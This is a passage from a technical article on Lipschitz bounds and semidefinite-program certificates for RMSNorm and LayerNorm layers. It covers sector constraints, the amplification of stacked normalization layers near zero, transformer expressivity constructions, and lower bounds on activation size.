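For a counterexample, let Λ = diag(1, 0), which keeps only the first coordinate, and let x = (1, −1), where the tangential direction is (1, 1). Adding 0.01·(−1, 2) to x gives (0.99, −0.98). With ε = 10⁻⁵, the output changes from (1.000, −1.000) to (1.005, −0.995). The first input coordinate fell by 0.01 and the first output coordinate rose by 0.005, so the product of the two changes is −0.00005 and the constraint fails. The first output rose because the second input coordinate shrank more in magnitude than the first,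 which reduced the divisor by more than the first coordinate lost.

The failure does not depend on ε. As ε goes to 0, the layer at x removes the radial part of a small displacement and keeps the tangential part. The tangential part of (−1, 2) is (0.5, 0.5), and the product of the first coordinates of these two vectors is −0.5.

The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose a matrix M and a symmetric matrix R satisfy 2ΔnᵀMΔx − ΔnᵀRΔn ≥ 0 for all pairs of inputs.

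- Let w and t be perpendicular unit vectors. Place x far from the origin in the direction w, and displace it by a small multiple of t + k·w, where k is any number. The output change is then approximately the same multiple of t/s, since the layer flattens the part along w.
- As x moves outwards, the term with R shrinks like 1/s² and the term with M only like 1/s. The inequality therefore requires tᵀMt + k·tᵀMw ≥ 0. Because k can be a large positive or negative number, tᵀMw must be zero.
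- So Mw has no component perpendicular to w, for any w. Every vector is then an eigenvector of M, which is possible only if M = λI. Setting k = 0 shows that λ ≥ 0.
- Near the origin Δn is approximately Δx/√ε, so R can be at most 2λ√ε·I.

The sector constraint therefore implies every valid incremental constraint of this form. The skew-symmetric equalities no longer hold, and the other matrices are also ruled out. Adding a large enough positive term in ‖Δx‖² makes other choices of M valid but weakens the inequality.

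Unlike division by the norm, ReLU acts elementwise, so each coordinate satisfies its own incremental constraint and has its own multiplier. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch et al., 2020) collects these multipliers in a diagonal matrix T. A ReLU layer of width 768 has 768 multipliers, compared with one for an RMSNorm layer of the same width.

A similar confusion between one input and two caused an error in LipSDP, a widely used method for bounding a network's Lipschitz constant. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced the method, which replaces the network's activations with constraints they satisfy. Its most accurate variant also coupled pairs of neurons through terms such as T = (e₁ − e₂)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ, where eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. This coupling is valid between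 two coordinates of one input, because both pass through the same function, but not for differences between two inputs. For the ReLU inputs (0, 1) and (−1.5, 0), the expression that should be non-negative equals −3 (Pauli and colleagues print −2, but either value violates the condition). Pauli and colleagues also built a small tanh network that approximates a cosine and so has a Lipschitz constant of about 1. With the faulty condition, LipSDP certifies an arbitrarily small constant for this network.

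### What one sector leaves out

At an input of RMS size 1 with ε = 10⁻⁵, the tangential gain is 1 and the radial gain is 0.00001, but the sector [0, 316] allows a gain of 316 in both directions. If a proof could narrow the sector to [0, 1] for the inputs of interest, the bound would be right for tangential changes but would still allow a radial gain 100,000 times too large.

Multiplying an input of RMS 1 by 1.1 is a radial change of RMS size 0.1, and it changes the output by about 0.0000009. The sector [0, 1] allows an output change of 0.1, and the sector [0, 316] allows 31.6, although the bounded output cannot change by more than 2. In a proof based on the sector, an earlier layer that only rescales activations therefore counts in full, even though the normalization cancels nearly all of its effect.

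The sector [0, 1/s] is loose because it ignores the direction of x. For a fixed small change Δx and ε close to 0, the output changes Δn cover the whole surface of the ball that the sector describes as x ranges over all vectors of one size. This is because each point on the surface is the tangential part of Δx, scaled by 1/s, for some direction of x. The sector is therefore a good description when the direction of x is unknown, but only one point on the surface is possible once the direction is known.

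Fazlyab and colleagues define a more general sector between two matrices K₁ and K₂, which could have a small gain in one direction and a large gain in the others. This helps if all inputs in the set point in roughly the same direction, but it can't help over all inputs, because the small-gain direction changes with x.

### A small semidefinite program

Let u be an input with two coordinates, W = diag(2, 0.5) a linear map, and f(u) = n(Wu) the result of applying RMSNorm in two dimensions. As in the one-dimensional ReLU example, a Lipschitz bound L holds if some λ ≥ 0 satisfies

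L²‖Δu‖² − ‖Δn‖² − 2λ⟨Δn, WΔu − √ε·Δn⟩ ≥ 0

for all vectors Δu and Δn. Because W is diagonal, the condition splits into one 2 × 2 matrix per coordinate, where w is the entry of W:

| | Δu | Δn |
|---|---|---|
| Δu | L² | −λw |
| Δn | −λw | 2λ√ε − 1 |

Such a matrix has no negative eigenvalue exactly when its diagonal entries and its determinant are non-negative, so L² must be at least λ²w²/(2λ√ε − 1). The best choice is λ = 1/√ε, which gives L = 2/√ε, or 632 for ε = 10⁻⁵. The gain at the origin is also 632, so the bound is exact. For every W, the bound equals the product of the separate constants, which here are 2 for W and 316 for the division. The semidefinite program improves on that product only when another map follows.

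Add V = diag(0.5, 2) after the normalization, so that f(u) = V·n(Wu). Without the normalization in between, V and W would cancel. The product of the constants is 2 × 316 × 2 = 1,265. In the matrices, the 1 in the lower right corner becomes v², the square of the entry of V. The two coordinates now require

L² ≥ 4λ²/(2λ√ε − 0.25) and L² ≥ 0.25λ²/(2λ√ε − 4)

The first right-hand side increases with λ in the relevant range and the second decreases, so the best λ makes them equal. They are equal at λ = 2.125/√ε, which gives the bound L = 2.125/√ε = 672.

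| Method | Bound times √ε | Bound for ε = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the three constants | 4 | 1,265 |
| Semidefinite program, one multiplier | 2.125 | 672 |
| Separate multiplier for each coordinate (invalid) | 1 | 316.2 |
| Actual Lipschitz constant | 1.016 | 321.3 |

The third row gives the result when a program treats RMSNorm as an elementwise activation. The program then optimizes λ separately for each coordinate, and the resulting bound is smaller than the true constant. A small step from u = (0.0011, 0.0044) in the direction (10, −7) is amplified 321.3 times, which exceeds the bound, so the certificate is false. The difference is under 2 per cent here, but the solver's output would not reveal it.

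The valid bound is loose because the program multiplies the worst orientation, which occurs at large inputs, by the worst denominator, which occurs only at zero. At the origin, V and W cancel and the gain is exactly 1/√ε. For inputs much larger than √ε, the layer removes the radial part of each change, V and W no longer cancel, and the gain is up to 2.125/s.

In a deeper network, the same block joins the blocks for the other layers. LipSDP with diagonal multipliers gives the tightest bounds available in polynomial time, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), but it has severe difficulty with deep and wide networks. An RMSNorm layer adds only one multiplier to the problem but a full set of rows and columns to the matrix.

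### An exact encoding, and what relaxation removes

Quadratic constraints can describe normalization exactly if the denominator becomes a variable of its own:

s² = ‖x‖²/d + ε

s·y = x

s ≥ √ε

For each x, the first and third conditions determine s, and the second gives y = x/s. The solutions are exactly the input-output pairs of RMSNorm. Replacing x with the centred vector gives the version for LayerNorm. To compare two inputs, a program can include two copies of these variables.

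The resulting optimization problem is not convex because it contains products of variables. The standard remedy is to collect all variables and a 1 in a vector v and replace vvᵀ with a matrix P, which makes every quadratic constraint linear in the entries of P. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach for ReLU networks. An exact problem would also require P to have rank 1, but the relaxation requires only that P be positive semidefinite. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) bounds the equivalent dual problem for any quadratic objective and constraints, so its formulation also covers this encoding of normalization.

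Dropping the rank condition means that the constraints need to hold only on average over several candidate points. For example, when d = 1, ε = 10⁻⁵ and the input is known to be exactly x = 1, the true output is 0.999995. Two candidates, s ≈ 1.003 with y = 1 and s ≈ −0.997 with y = −1, each violate the constraints, but their averages meet all three conditions: s² averages 1.00001, s·y averages 1 and s averages 0.00316. The average of y is 0, so the relaxation can't exclude an output of 0 even though the input is fixed.

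In this example y² is 1 for both candidates, so the constraint ‖y‖² ≤ d does not remove them. Without it, though, the relaxed output could be any number. The constraint is redundant in the exact encoding, as are the equalities xᵢyⱼ = xⱼyᵢ, which are the skew-symmetric constraints written by coordinate. After relaxation, the three original conditions no longer imply these constraints.

Bounds on s help most. If s is known to lie between a and b, a proof can add the quadratic constraint (s − a)(b − s) ≥ 0. In the example, limits of 0.5 and 2 reduce the interval of possible outputs from [0, 1] to [0.80, 1], and limits of 0.9 and 1.1 reduce it to [0.995, 1]. Existing relaxations for ReLU networks similarly depend on lower and upper bounds for each activation, which a faster method computes first.

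The relaxation needs a large matrix, with 1,538 rows for one token at d = 768, whereas the sector constraint needs a single multiplier. Dathathri and colleagues report that general interior-point solvers need memory proportional to the fourth power of the number of neurons, while the memory their own method needs grows linearly. Depth also makes the relaxed problem harder to solve. Ueda and colleagues tested whether it has a solution with P strictly positive definite, which solvers rely on for numerical stability. On networks with 20 neurons per layer trained on MNIST handwritten digits, a high-precision solver finished 98 per cent of these tests at 2 layers, 18 per cent at 10 and none at 16. They attribute much of the difficulty to the ReLU equality and the upper bounds on activations. Their networks had no normalization layers, and encoding those would add further equalities.

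### Group activations and published constraints

The published constraints closest to the one for normalization are for activations that act on groups of coordinates. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) covers GroupSort, which sorts the numbers within each group, and the Householder activation, which reflects some inputs and leaves others unchanged. Sorting has Lipschitz constant 1 and preserves the sum of each group, so the constraint for one group combines λ(‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖²) ≥ 0, with a single λ ≥ 0, and equality terms for the sum, whose multipliers may have either sign.

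As with RMSNorm, the inequality for a group has only one multiplier, but RMSNorm satisfies a stronger inequality. Sorting can violate the sector constraint. In ascending order, it maps (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (2, −1) to (−1, 2), so the output change is exactly opposite to the input change. LayerNorm has an analogue of the preserved sum. The coordinates of n(c) always sum to zero, so (1ᵀΔn)·(gᵀΔx) = 0 for every vector g, where 1 is the vector of ones. Such terms may not improve a bound. In the tests of Pauli and colleagues, setting some of the extra multipliers to zero left the results unchanged.

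Their paper also shows that splitting a layer into familiar pieces can loosen the Lipschitz bound. Sorting two numbers is equivalent to a small ReLU network with a skip path, but applying LipSDP to that network gives a bound of √2 instead of 1, because the constraints on the separate ReLUs don't capture how the pieces fit together.

Published results on normalization itself do not appear to include a sector constraint. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the output z of RMSNorm without ε satisfies zᵀΓ⁻²z = d, where Γ is the diagonal matrix of γ. This is the norm constraint from above as an equality, for one input at a time. With ε > 0 it becomes the inequality zᵀΓ⁻²z ≤ d. *Stable Transformer-Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (2026), which studies a controller whose costs are set by a transformer, models LayerNorm with ε and a lower bound σ_min ≥ 0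 on the standard deviation of each token. Emadi bounds the Lipschitz constant. Work on semidefinite bounds still starts from elementwise activations. For example, *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls a bound on the slope of the activation function the fundamental idea of the method. The sector constraint for n(x) follows from the 1977 theorem in one line, so someone may well have written it down before, but the standard formulations of LipSDP do not include it.

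## When is the amplification real, and when is it slack in the proof?

RMSNorm with ε = 10⁻⁵ reaches a gain of 316 only for vectors close to zero. A bound that contains this factor is loose if the network never sends such vectors to the layer, but it may reflect the network's actual sensitivity if the network does.

### A feedback loop that amplifies small differences

Suppose that the next state of a system depends on its current state x through

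x⁺ = a·x + b·n(x)

with a = 0.5, b = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵. The gain at the origin is 0.5 + 316.2, or about 316.7. One way to prove stability is to show that the map is a contraction, which means that any two trajectories get closer by at least a fixed factor at every step. The sum of the gains proves this only if a + b/√ε is below 1, so b would have to be below about 0.0016.

For b = 1, the failure is real. Both terms point along x, so the state keeps its direction and only its size changes. A trajectory that starts at an RMS size of one millionth grows as follows.

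| Step | RMS size of the state |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.00032 |
| 2 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 1.049 |
| 4 | 1.525 |
| 5 | 1.762 |
| 10 | 1.993 |

The origin is an unstable fixed point. The other fixed points satisfy x = a·x + b·x/s, which gives s = b/(1 − a) = 2, so they form a sphere of vectors with an RMS size of about 2. On this sphere the tangential gain is a + b/s, which is exactly 1, and the radial gain is a + bε/s³, or about 0.5. The loop therefore roughly halves a radial disturbance at each step, but a tangential disturbance persists because it leads to another fixed point.

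Two trajectories that start on opposite sides of the origin, each with an RMS size of one millionth, differ by 0.000002 at the start and by 4 in the end, when they settle at different fixed points. A contraction can't have two fixed points, because it would have to bring them closer together without moving either. This holds in any norm, so no choice of multipliers or coordinates can yield a valid proof of contraction. Boundedness is easy to prove. Since n(x) always has an RMS size below 1, the RMS size of the next state is less than half the current size plus 1. Trajectories that start inside the sphere stay inside it, and all others approach it.

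The condition on b is exact for this loop. Because s is never below √ε, the sphere of fixed points exists only if b/(1 − a) exceeds √ε, which gives the same threshold of 0.0016. Below it, the loop is a contraction.

### Why proofs about a zero equilibrium meet the steepest point

Stability proofs usually choose coordinates in which the equilibrium is zero. Networks in such proofs often have no biases, so that a zero state produces a zero output and the equilibrium stays at zero. This works well with ReLU, which is no steeper at zero than elsewhere. With RMSNorm, the same choice places the equilibrium at the one input where the gain is 1/√ε. Reversing the sign of the feedback doesn't help, because with b = −1 in the loop above, the state overshoots zero at every step and ends up alternating between x and −x, with an RMS size of 0.67.

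The problem depends on the vector that enters the layer at equilibrium, and coordinates can hide it. Add a constant input u of RMS size 3 to the original loop:

x⁺ = 0.5·x + n(x) + u

The equilibrium x* now points along u and has an RMS size of 8, since 8 = 4 + 1 + 3. Taking e = x − x* as the state still puts the equilibrium at zero, but the layer's input there is x*, not zero.

A proof about this equilibrium has to compare each input only with x*. For any two inputs x and y, the ratio of output change to input change is at most

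2 / (s(x) + s(y))

We can derive this by again treating ε as an extra coordinate of both vectors, so that the map projects them onto a sphere of radius √d. Let p and q be the lengths of the extended vectors and D the distance between them. By the law of cosines, the squared distance between the points on the sphere is d·(D² − (p − q)²)/(pq). Because D is at most p + q, this is at most 4d·D²/(p + q)². Dropping the extra coordinate cannot increase the distance, and p + q equals √d·(s(x) + s(y)).

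With y = x*, the ratio is at most 2/8 = 0.25 for every x, including the origin, so each step reduces the distance to x* by at least 75%. All trajectories therefore converge to x*, although the map's Lipschitz constant is still 316.7 and two trajectories that start near the origin can move apart in the first step. If the equilibrium is zero, the same inequality only bounds the ratio by 2/(2√ε), which is 316.

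### Many normalization layers in a row

Stacking layers multiplies their gains at zero. Without biases, each layer maps zero to zero, so at zero input every layer in the stack is at its steepest point. For k normalization maps in a row, the Jacobian at the origin is ε^(−k/2) times the identity matrix. For k = 12 and ε = 10⁻⁵ this factor is 10³⁰, which equals the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

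The whole stack simplifies to a single layer. One layer turns a mean square of m into m/(m + ε), so it turns the reciprocal 1/m into 1 + ε/m. Repeating this k times gives

output = x / √(S·m + ε^k), with S = 1 + ε + … + ε^(k−1)

For ε = 10⁻⁵, S is about 1.00001. Twelve layers therefore act almost exactly like one layer with a stabilizer of 10⁻⁶⁰.

| RMS size of input | Gain of one layer | Gain of twelve layers |
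|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 316 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 316 | 10¹⁰ |
| 0 | 316 | 10³⁰ |

A gain near 10³⁰ requires an input whose RMS size is well below 10⁻³⁰, and the only half-precision input that small is zero. A vector with the smallest positive half-precision value in every coordinate leaves the third RMSNorm layer with an RMS size of 0.88. In half precision, the stack's output therefore jumps from zero to nearly full size at the smallest possible step, an output-to-input ratio of about 17 million.

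A bias after each layer breaks this chain at zero input. Suppose all twelve layers have the same bias β, of RMS size 0.1. At zero input, the second layer receives β and has a gain of 10, while each later layer receives a vector of RMS size about 1.1 and has a gain of about 0.9. The gain of the whole stack at zero falls from 10³⁰ to about 1,200. For LayerNorm, β can't be the same in every coordinate, because the next layer's centring would remove it.

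But a small bias only moves the steep point. The output n(x) can be any vector of RMS size below 1, so some small x gives n(x) = −β, which makes the second layer's input zero. Working backwards from the last layer, one can find an input for which every layer receives a vector of RMS size about 0.0003 or less. If there are more dimensions than layers, some direction is tangential at every layer, and a change in that direction is amplified about 9.5 × 10²⁹ times.

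A bias with an RMS size above 1 rules this out because n(x) can't cancel it. With β of RMS size 1.5, the second layer's input always has an RMS size of at least 0.5, so the gain there is at most 2. That input also has a positive dot product with β, and normalization keeps it positive, so every later input has an RMS size of at least 1.5 and a gain of at most 2/3. The whole stack then has a gain of at most 316 × 2 × (2/3)¹⁰, or about 11, at every input. The product of global constants is still 10³⁰, so a proof has to account for the bias to get the smaller bound.

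### The cap on output changes

The RMS difference between two outputs is always below 2, so the Lipschitz bound 1/√ε is informative only for input changes of RMS size below about 2√ε. The two-point inequality gives the exact worst case at every distance. For inputs a fixed distance apart, s(x) + s(y) is smallest when y = −x, so the largest output change for an input change of RMS size δ is δ/√(δ²/4 + ε).

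| RMS size of input change | Change allowed by 1/√ε | Largest actual output change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 0.001 | 0.316 | 0.312 |
| 0.0063 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 0.01 | 3.16 | 1.69 |
| 0.1 | 31.6 | 1.996 |
| 1 | 316 | 2.000 |

The cap also holds with ε = 0, which Chiang and colleagues use to justify modelling a transformer with numbers of limited range.

The cap alone rarely proves that a network's answer stays the same. If the layers after the normalization can produce both answers from some normalized vectors, the distance between those vectors is within the cap. The cap does keep errors from growing without limit. A bound that multiplies by 316 and passes 31.6 to the next layer can pass 2 instead, and the loop above shows that this is enough to prove boundedness.

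### Scale cancellation

Away from the origin, RMSNorm responds to relative changes. If an input changes by 1 per cent of its length, the RMS size of the output change is at most about 0.01, whether the input's RMS size is 0.1 or 1,000. The same holds for LayerNorm if length is measured after centring.

As a result, the layer nearly cancels the scale of the weight matrix before it. Replacing W by c·W has exactly the same effect on n(Wx) as dividing ε by c². The product of global Lipschitz constants, however, grows in proportion to c. The table uses W = c·I and an input with RMS 1.

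| c | Product of global constants | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.16 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 316 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 31,623 | 1.00 |

Multiplying the weights by 100 makes the bound 100 times worse without changing the network's behaviour at ordinary inputs. Dividing them by 100 has the same effect as raising ε to 0.1, so the resulting improvement in the bound is real.

A general matrix W doesn't cancel completely. If W stretches every vector by a factor between m and M, then Wx has RMS size at least m times that of x, so the gain from x to n(Wx) is at most M/(m·r) for an input of RMS size r. For the matrix diag(2, 0.5) from the earlier semidefinite program and r = 1, this bound is 4, while the bound over all inputs is 632. Away from zero, the bound depends on how unevenly W stretches vectors, not on W's overall size.

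Scale cancellation also explains why the product of 10³⁰ is consistent with the reduction that Than finds at large variances, which grows exponentially with the number of normalization layers. Without biases, the variance after a normalization layer can grow above 1 only through the weights, so dividing by a large standard deviation removes a scale that the weights introduced. The reduction is large compared with the same network without normalization, whose constant may contain the full product of the weight norms. Both results multiply the gains of successive layers, but Than's uses the gains at large activations, while the product of 10³⁰ uses the gains at zero.

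### Networks that use the amplification

Some theoretical constructions for what a transformer can compute on strings of any length depend on the steep region. Attention averages over tokens, so one token among n contributes only about 1/n to the average. A lemma by Hahn shows that if every other operation has a finite Lipschitz constant, changing one input symbol changes the output by only O(1/n). A network that must distinguish strings differing in a single symbol then becomes less certain as the strings get longer.

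Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, studied this with PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. They built a two-layer transformer by hand that always gives the right answer. It works in four steps:

1. Attention averages over the string to compute k/n, where k is the number of ones.
2. A feed-forward network marks position k with the value 1/n and gives all other positions 0.
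3. Two attention heads, one favouring odd positions and the other even positions, read this mark with opposite signs.
4. The sign of the result s gives the answer.

For even n, the magnitude of s is 2·tanh(c)/n², where c is a constant of the construction. The answer is correct at every length, but as n grows, s approaches zero and the output probability approaches one half.

LayerNorm with ε = 0 restores the signal. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that leaves only the vector (s, −s, 0, …, 0). However small s is, LayerNorm maps this vector to √(d/2) times (1, −1, 0, …, 0) if s is positive and to the opposite vector if s is negative. A final weight can then make the network as confident as desired at every length. In their experiments with these hand-built networks, the error measure did not depend on length when ε = 0. When ε > 0, it was better than without LayerNorm but still got worse as strings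 grew longer.

The formula shows how quickly a typical stabilizer undoes the amplification. The next table uses c = 1, ε = 10⁻⁵ and d = 18, the dimension of their construction after they add a negated copy of each value to remove the effect of centring. The table ignores the moderate rescaling of s by earlier normalization layers.

| Length n | Signal s | After LayerNorm, ε = 10⁻⁵ | After LayerNorm, ε = 0 |
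|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.015 | 2.55 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.00015 | 0.048 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000015 | 0.00048 | 3 |

Yang and Chiang compare two numbers in a similar way, by subtracting them and letting LayerNorm enlarge the difference to ±1. LayerNorm can't act on selected coordinates only, so *The Transformer Cookbook* first clips every coordinate to δ or −δ, where δ is the smallest magnitude present. The *Cookbook* assumes that the vector has mean zero before clipping, but clipping can change the mean. For example, clipping (2, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) gives a mean of −1/3, and LayerNorm then returns (1.41, −0.71, −0.71). Storing each value together with its negative keeps the mean at zero.

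Another construction uses scale cancellation. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, needed to look up stored values by an integer index x. At position i, attention can compute x only as the average x/i. Their layer-norm hash applies normalization to

(x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i)

The common factor 1/i cancels, so the result depends only on x. They scale the output to length 1, and the dot product of the hashes of q and k is

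(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

which equals 1 only if q = k. Attention can therefore find the position whose index matches. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) still uses this hash and proves that for different integers up to T the dot product is at most 1 − 1/(4(T² + 1)²). For T = 100 the guaranteed gap is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. The actual smallest gap, between 99 and 100, is about twice that, so attention needs very large weights to tell neighbouring indices apart.

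The hash has to normalize only four coordinates, because other values in the same vector would change the common factor. *The Transformer Cookbook* masks the other coordinates with an extra linear map before the normalization, and *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) also reads the hash through a masked pre-norm. The hash also needs ε to be negligible. For x = 1, the vector has RMS size 1/i, so at position i = 1,000 with ε = 10⁻⁵, the output has only 30 per cent of its full length and the dot product no longer tests for equality.

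Whether these constructions work on real hardware depends on how precisely numbers are stored. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) use a fixed-point format with b bits after the binary point, so the smallest non-zero ε is 2^(−b). If b grows with the logarithm of the input length N, ε can shrink as a power of 1/N. For transformers with extra filler symbols in the input, they prove that constant precision gives the power of constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, which can't compute PARITY. Growing precision adds threshold gates, which make it possible to compute PARITY.

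### How often the steep region matters

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi et al., 2026) proves that, with a fixed ε > 0, a transformer can't compute any non-constant yes-or-no function with a fixed margin on arbitrarily long strings. The proof bounds the amplification over L layers by (1 + 1/√ε)^L, where the added 1 is a technical convenience. The bound on the effect of flipping one symbol contains this factor twice, once for each of the two strings, and divides by N.

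For two layers and ε = 10⁻⁵, the two factors together come to about 10¹⁰, so the theorem excludes a function only at lengths of about 10¹⁰ times further constants. For twelve layers, the factors come to about 10⁶⁰. Both figures are upper limits, and Kövér and colleagues don't show that any string reaches them. In the PARITY construction above, the signal fades after a few dozen symbols unless the final weight is very large.

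Kövér and colleagues also analyse ε = 0, where no such bound exists. They find that the parameter settings that bring a vector close to division by zero, the "danger zones", take up very little volume. All D − 1 free coordinates of a centred vector must fall below a size threshold together, so the volume scales as that threshold to the power D − 1. For D = 768, halving the threshold divides the volume by about 10²³¹. For almost every choice of parameters, the network therefore fails at PARITY once strings are long enough, even though Chiang and Cholak found parameters that succeed. The argument concerns random parameters, so it doesn't rule out steep points in a particular trained network or for inputs chosen by an adversary.

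Training doesn't necessarily find these solutions. Chiang and Cholak could not train a transformer with ε = 10⁻⁵ on PARITY, despite trying many settings. They then varied the weight that computes k/n in their hand-built network with ε = 0. Near the weight's correct value, the error oscillated so rapidly that after even a small deviation, the solution would be hard for gradient descent to recover.

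In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) found a trade-off between weight size and LayerNorm amplification in networks that learn sensitive functions. At a fixed input length, a network can become sensitive through large weights or large amplification. Across the functions they trained on, smaller parameter norms went with larger amplification, and weight decay, a training penalty that shrinks the weights, was accompanied by an exponential increase in amplification. These were small models trained on short artificial strings, but they did move towards the steep region near the origin. Small weight matrices are therefore no evidence that a network stays away from that region, and a certificate has to establish separately how small the vectors being normalized can get.

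## How can a proof guarantee that activations stay away from the origin?

Suppose every vector entering a normalization layer has an RMS size of at least ρ, the activation lower bound. The layer then never operates at its steepest point, and its Lipschitz constant falls from 1/√ε to 1/√(ρ² + ε). With ε = 10⁻⁵ and ρ = 0.1, it falls from 316 to 10. This formula takes only a few lines to prove, but proving that the lower bound holds for every input a certificate covers is much harder.

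### The constant and the sector for inputs of size at least ρ

At every input of RMS size ρ or more, the local gain 1/s is at most 1/√(ρ² + ε). This bound doesn't by itself determine the Lipschitz constant, because excluding the ball of smaller inputs leaves a set that isn't convex. Between opposite points on the ball's surface, the shortest allowed path is π/2 times as long as the straight segment, so integrating the local gain bound along that path gives a Lipschitz bound that is 57 per cent too large.

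The earlier two-point bound, 2/(s(x) + s(y)), does settle it, because both denominators are at least √(ρ² + ε). The sector constraint needs a separate calculation. Split each input into a size and a direction by writing x₁ = s₁n₁ and x₂ = s₂n₂, where s is the denominator and n the output. With ε = 0, s is exactly the RMS size, and n is the direction scaled to RMS size 1. Multiplying out both sides confirms that

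⟨Δn, Δx⟩ = ½(s₁ + s₂)·‖Δn‖² + ½(s₁ − s₂)·(‖n₁‖² − ‖n₂‖²)

The last term is never negative. Since ‖n‖² = d·(1 − ε/s²), the input with the larger denominator also has the longer output, so both brackets have the same sign. Both denominators are at least √(ρ² + ε), and therefore

⟨Δn, Δx⟩ ≥ √(ρ² + ε)·‖Δn‖²

The incremental sector constraint with upper end 1/√(ρ² + ε) holds for every pair of inputs with RMS size at least ρ, including pairs on opposite sides of the excluded region around the origin. The Lipschitz constant 1/√(ρ² + ε) is the smallest possible, because the pair x and −x, both with RMS size ρ, attains it. The same is true for LayerNorm if ρ is a lower bound on the RMS size of the centred vector, which is the standard deviation of the coordinates.

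| Lower bound ρ | Constant for ε = 10⁻⁵ | Constant for ε = 10⁻⁶ | Constant for ε = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 316 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 302 | 707 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 95 | 99.5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Once ρ is a few times larger than √ε, ε hardly matters. A certificate with a good lower bound can therefore give a useful Lipschitz constant for a model whose ε is too small to give one on its own.

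With ε = 0, the two-point bound becomes

‖x/‖x‖ − y/‖y‖‖ ≤ 2·‖x − y‖ / (‖x‖ + ‖y‖)

for any two non-zero vectors. Dunkl and Williams published this inequality in 1964. Two vectors of equal length attain it. In spaces with other norms, it holds with 4 in place of 2, provided the same norm measures the distances and does the normalizing.

The improved sector also tightens the bounds from semidefinite programs. In the earlier example with W = diag(2, 0.5) before the normalization and V = diag(0.5, 2) after it, the program gave the bound 2.125/√ε, or 672. If Wu has an RMS size of at least 1, √(1 + ε) replaces √ε throughout, and the bound drops to 2.125. This matches the largest local gain on these inputs to within about one part in 100,000, so the earlier bound was loose only because of inputs near the origin. The lower bound on RMS size must hold for Wu rather than u. Since W halves one coordinate,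 u needs an RMS size of at least 2 to guarantee that Wu has an RMS size of at least 1.

An upper bound R on the input size gives a second inequality. When ε = 0, all outputs have the same length, so the last term of the identity is zero and ⟨Δn, Δx⟩ ≤ R·‖Δn‖². The sector allows a ball of output changes, and this inequality excludes those deep inside it. This may not lower a Lipschitz bound, because the worst cases lie on the ball's surface.

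### An explicit lower bound in a published proof

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks*, assume such a lower bound openly. They ask when inserting another residual block into a trained network improves its results on test data, and part of the answer is a bound on the gap between training and test performance. Each layer of their network normalizes the sum z + h(z) of the skip path and the branch. They assume that a positive number r_min exists with

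‖z + h(z)‖ ≥ r_min

for every input, every layer and every parameter setting in the model class. From this they derive the Lipschitz constant 2γ_max√d/r_min for the normalization, where γ_max is the largest absolute entry of the learned scale. Since r_min is a Euclidean length, it corresponds to ρ = r_min/√d.

An appendix relies on the stabilizer instead of the assumption and obtains the bound 2γ_max/√ε for all inputs. The factor 2 comes from using the triangle inequality to add the norms of the Jacobian's two terms, although the second term is subtracted and can't increase the norm. The table uses d = 768, r_min = 2.77 (so ρ = 0.1), ε = 10⁻⁵ and γ_max = 1.

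| Version | Published constant | Value | Smallest valid constant for RMSNorm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r_min, with ε = 0 | 2γ_max√d/r_min | 20 | γ_max√d/r_min | 10 |
| ε, with no lower bound | 2γ_max/√ε | 632 | γ_max/√ε | 316 |
| Both together | none | | γ_max/√(r_min²/d + ε) | 10 |

The lower bound improves on the stabilizer once r_min exceeds √(dε), which is 0.088 here.

The difference between the versions is tolerable for Cheng and colleagues' purpose because their bound contains the product of all layer constants only inside a logarithm. Going from ρ = 1 to the ε version multiplies each layer's constant by 316, which adds 5.8 to the logarithm per layer, or 69 for twelve layers. The amount of training data the bound requires grows in proportion to the logarithm. In a Lipschitz certificate, the same change over twelve layers multiplies the result by 10³⁰.

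The assumption is strong because it must hold for every parameter setting the class allows, not only the trained ones. If the class contains a linear branch that computes −z, the sum is zero and no r_min exists. The input x = 0 is also a problem, because the paper bounds the input only from above. If the branches output zero for a zero state, the first layer normalizes a zero vector.

Cheng and colleagues also apply the r_min version to LayerNorm, but it fails there because r_min bounds the vector's length before centring. The vector (100.001, 100, 100, 99.999) has length 200, so the published constant is 0.02. With ε = 0, swapping its first and last coordinates changes the input by 0.0028 and the output by 4, a ratio of about 1,400. The ε version is correct for both layers.

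### Where a lower bound can come from

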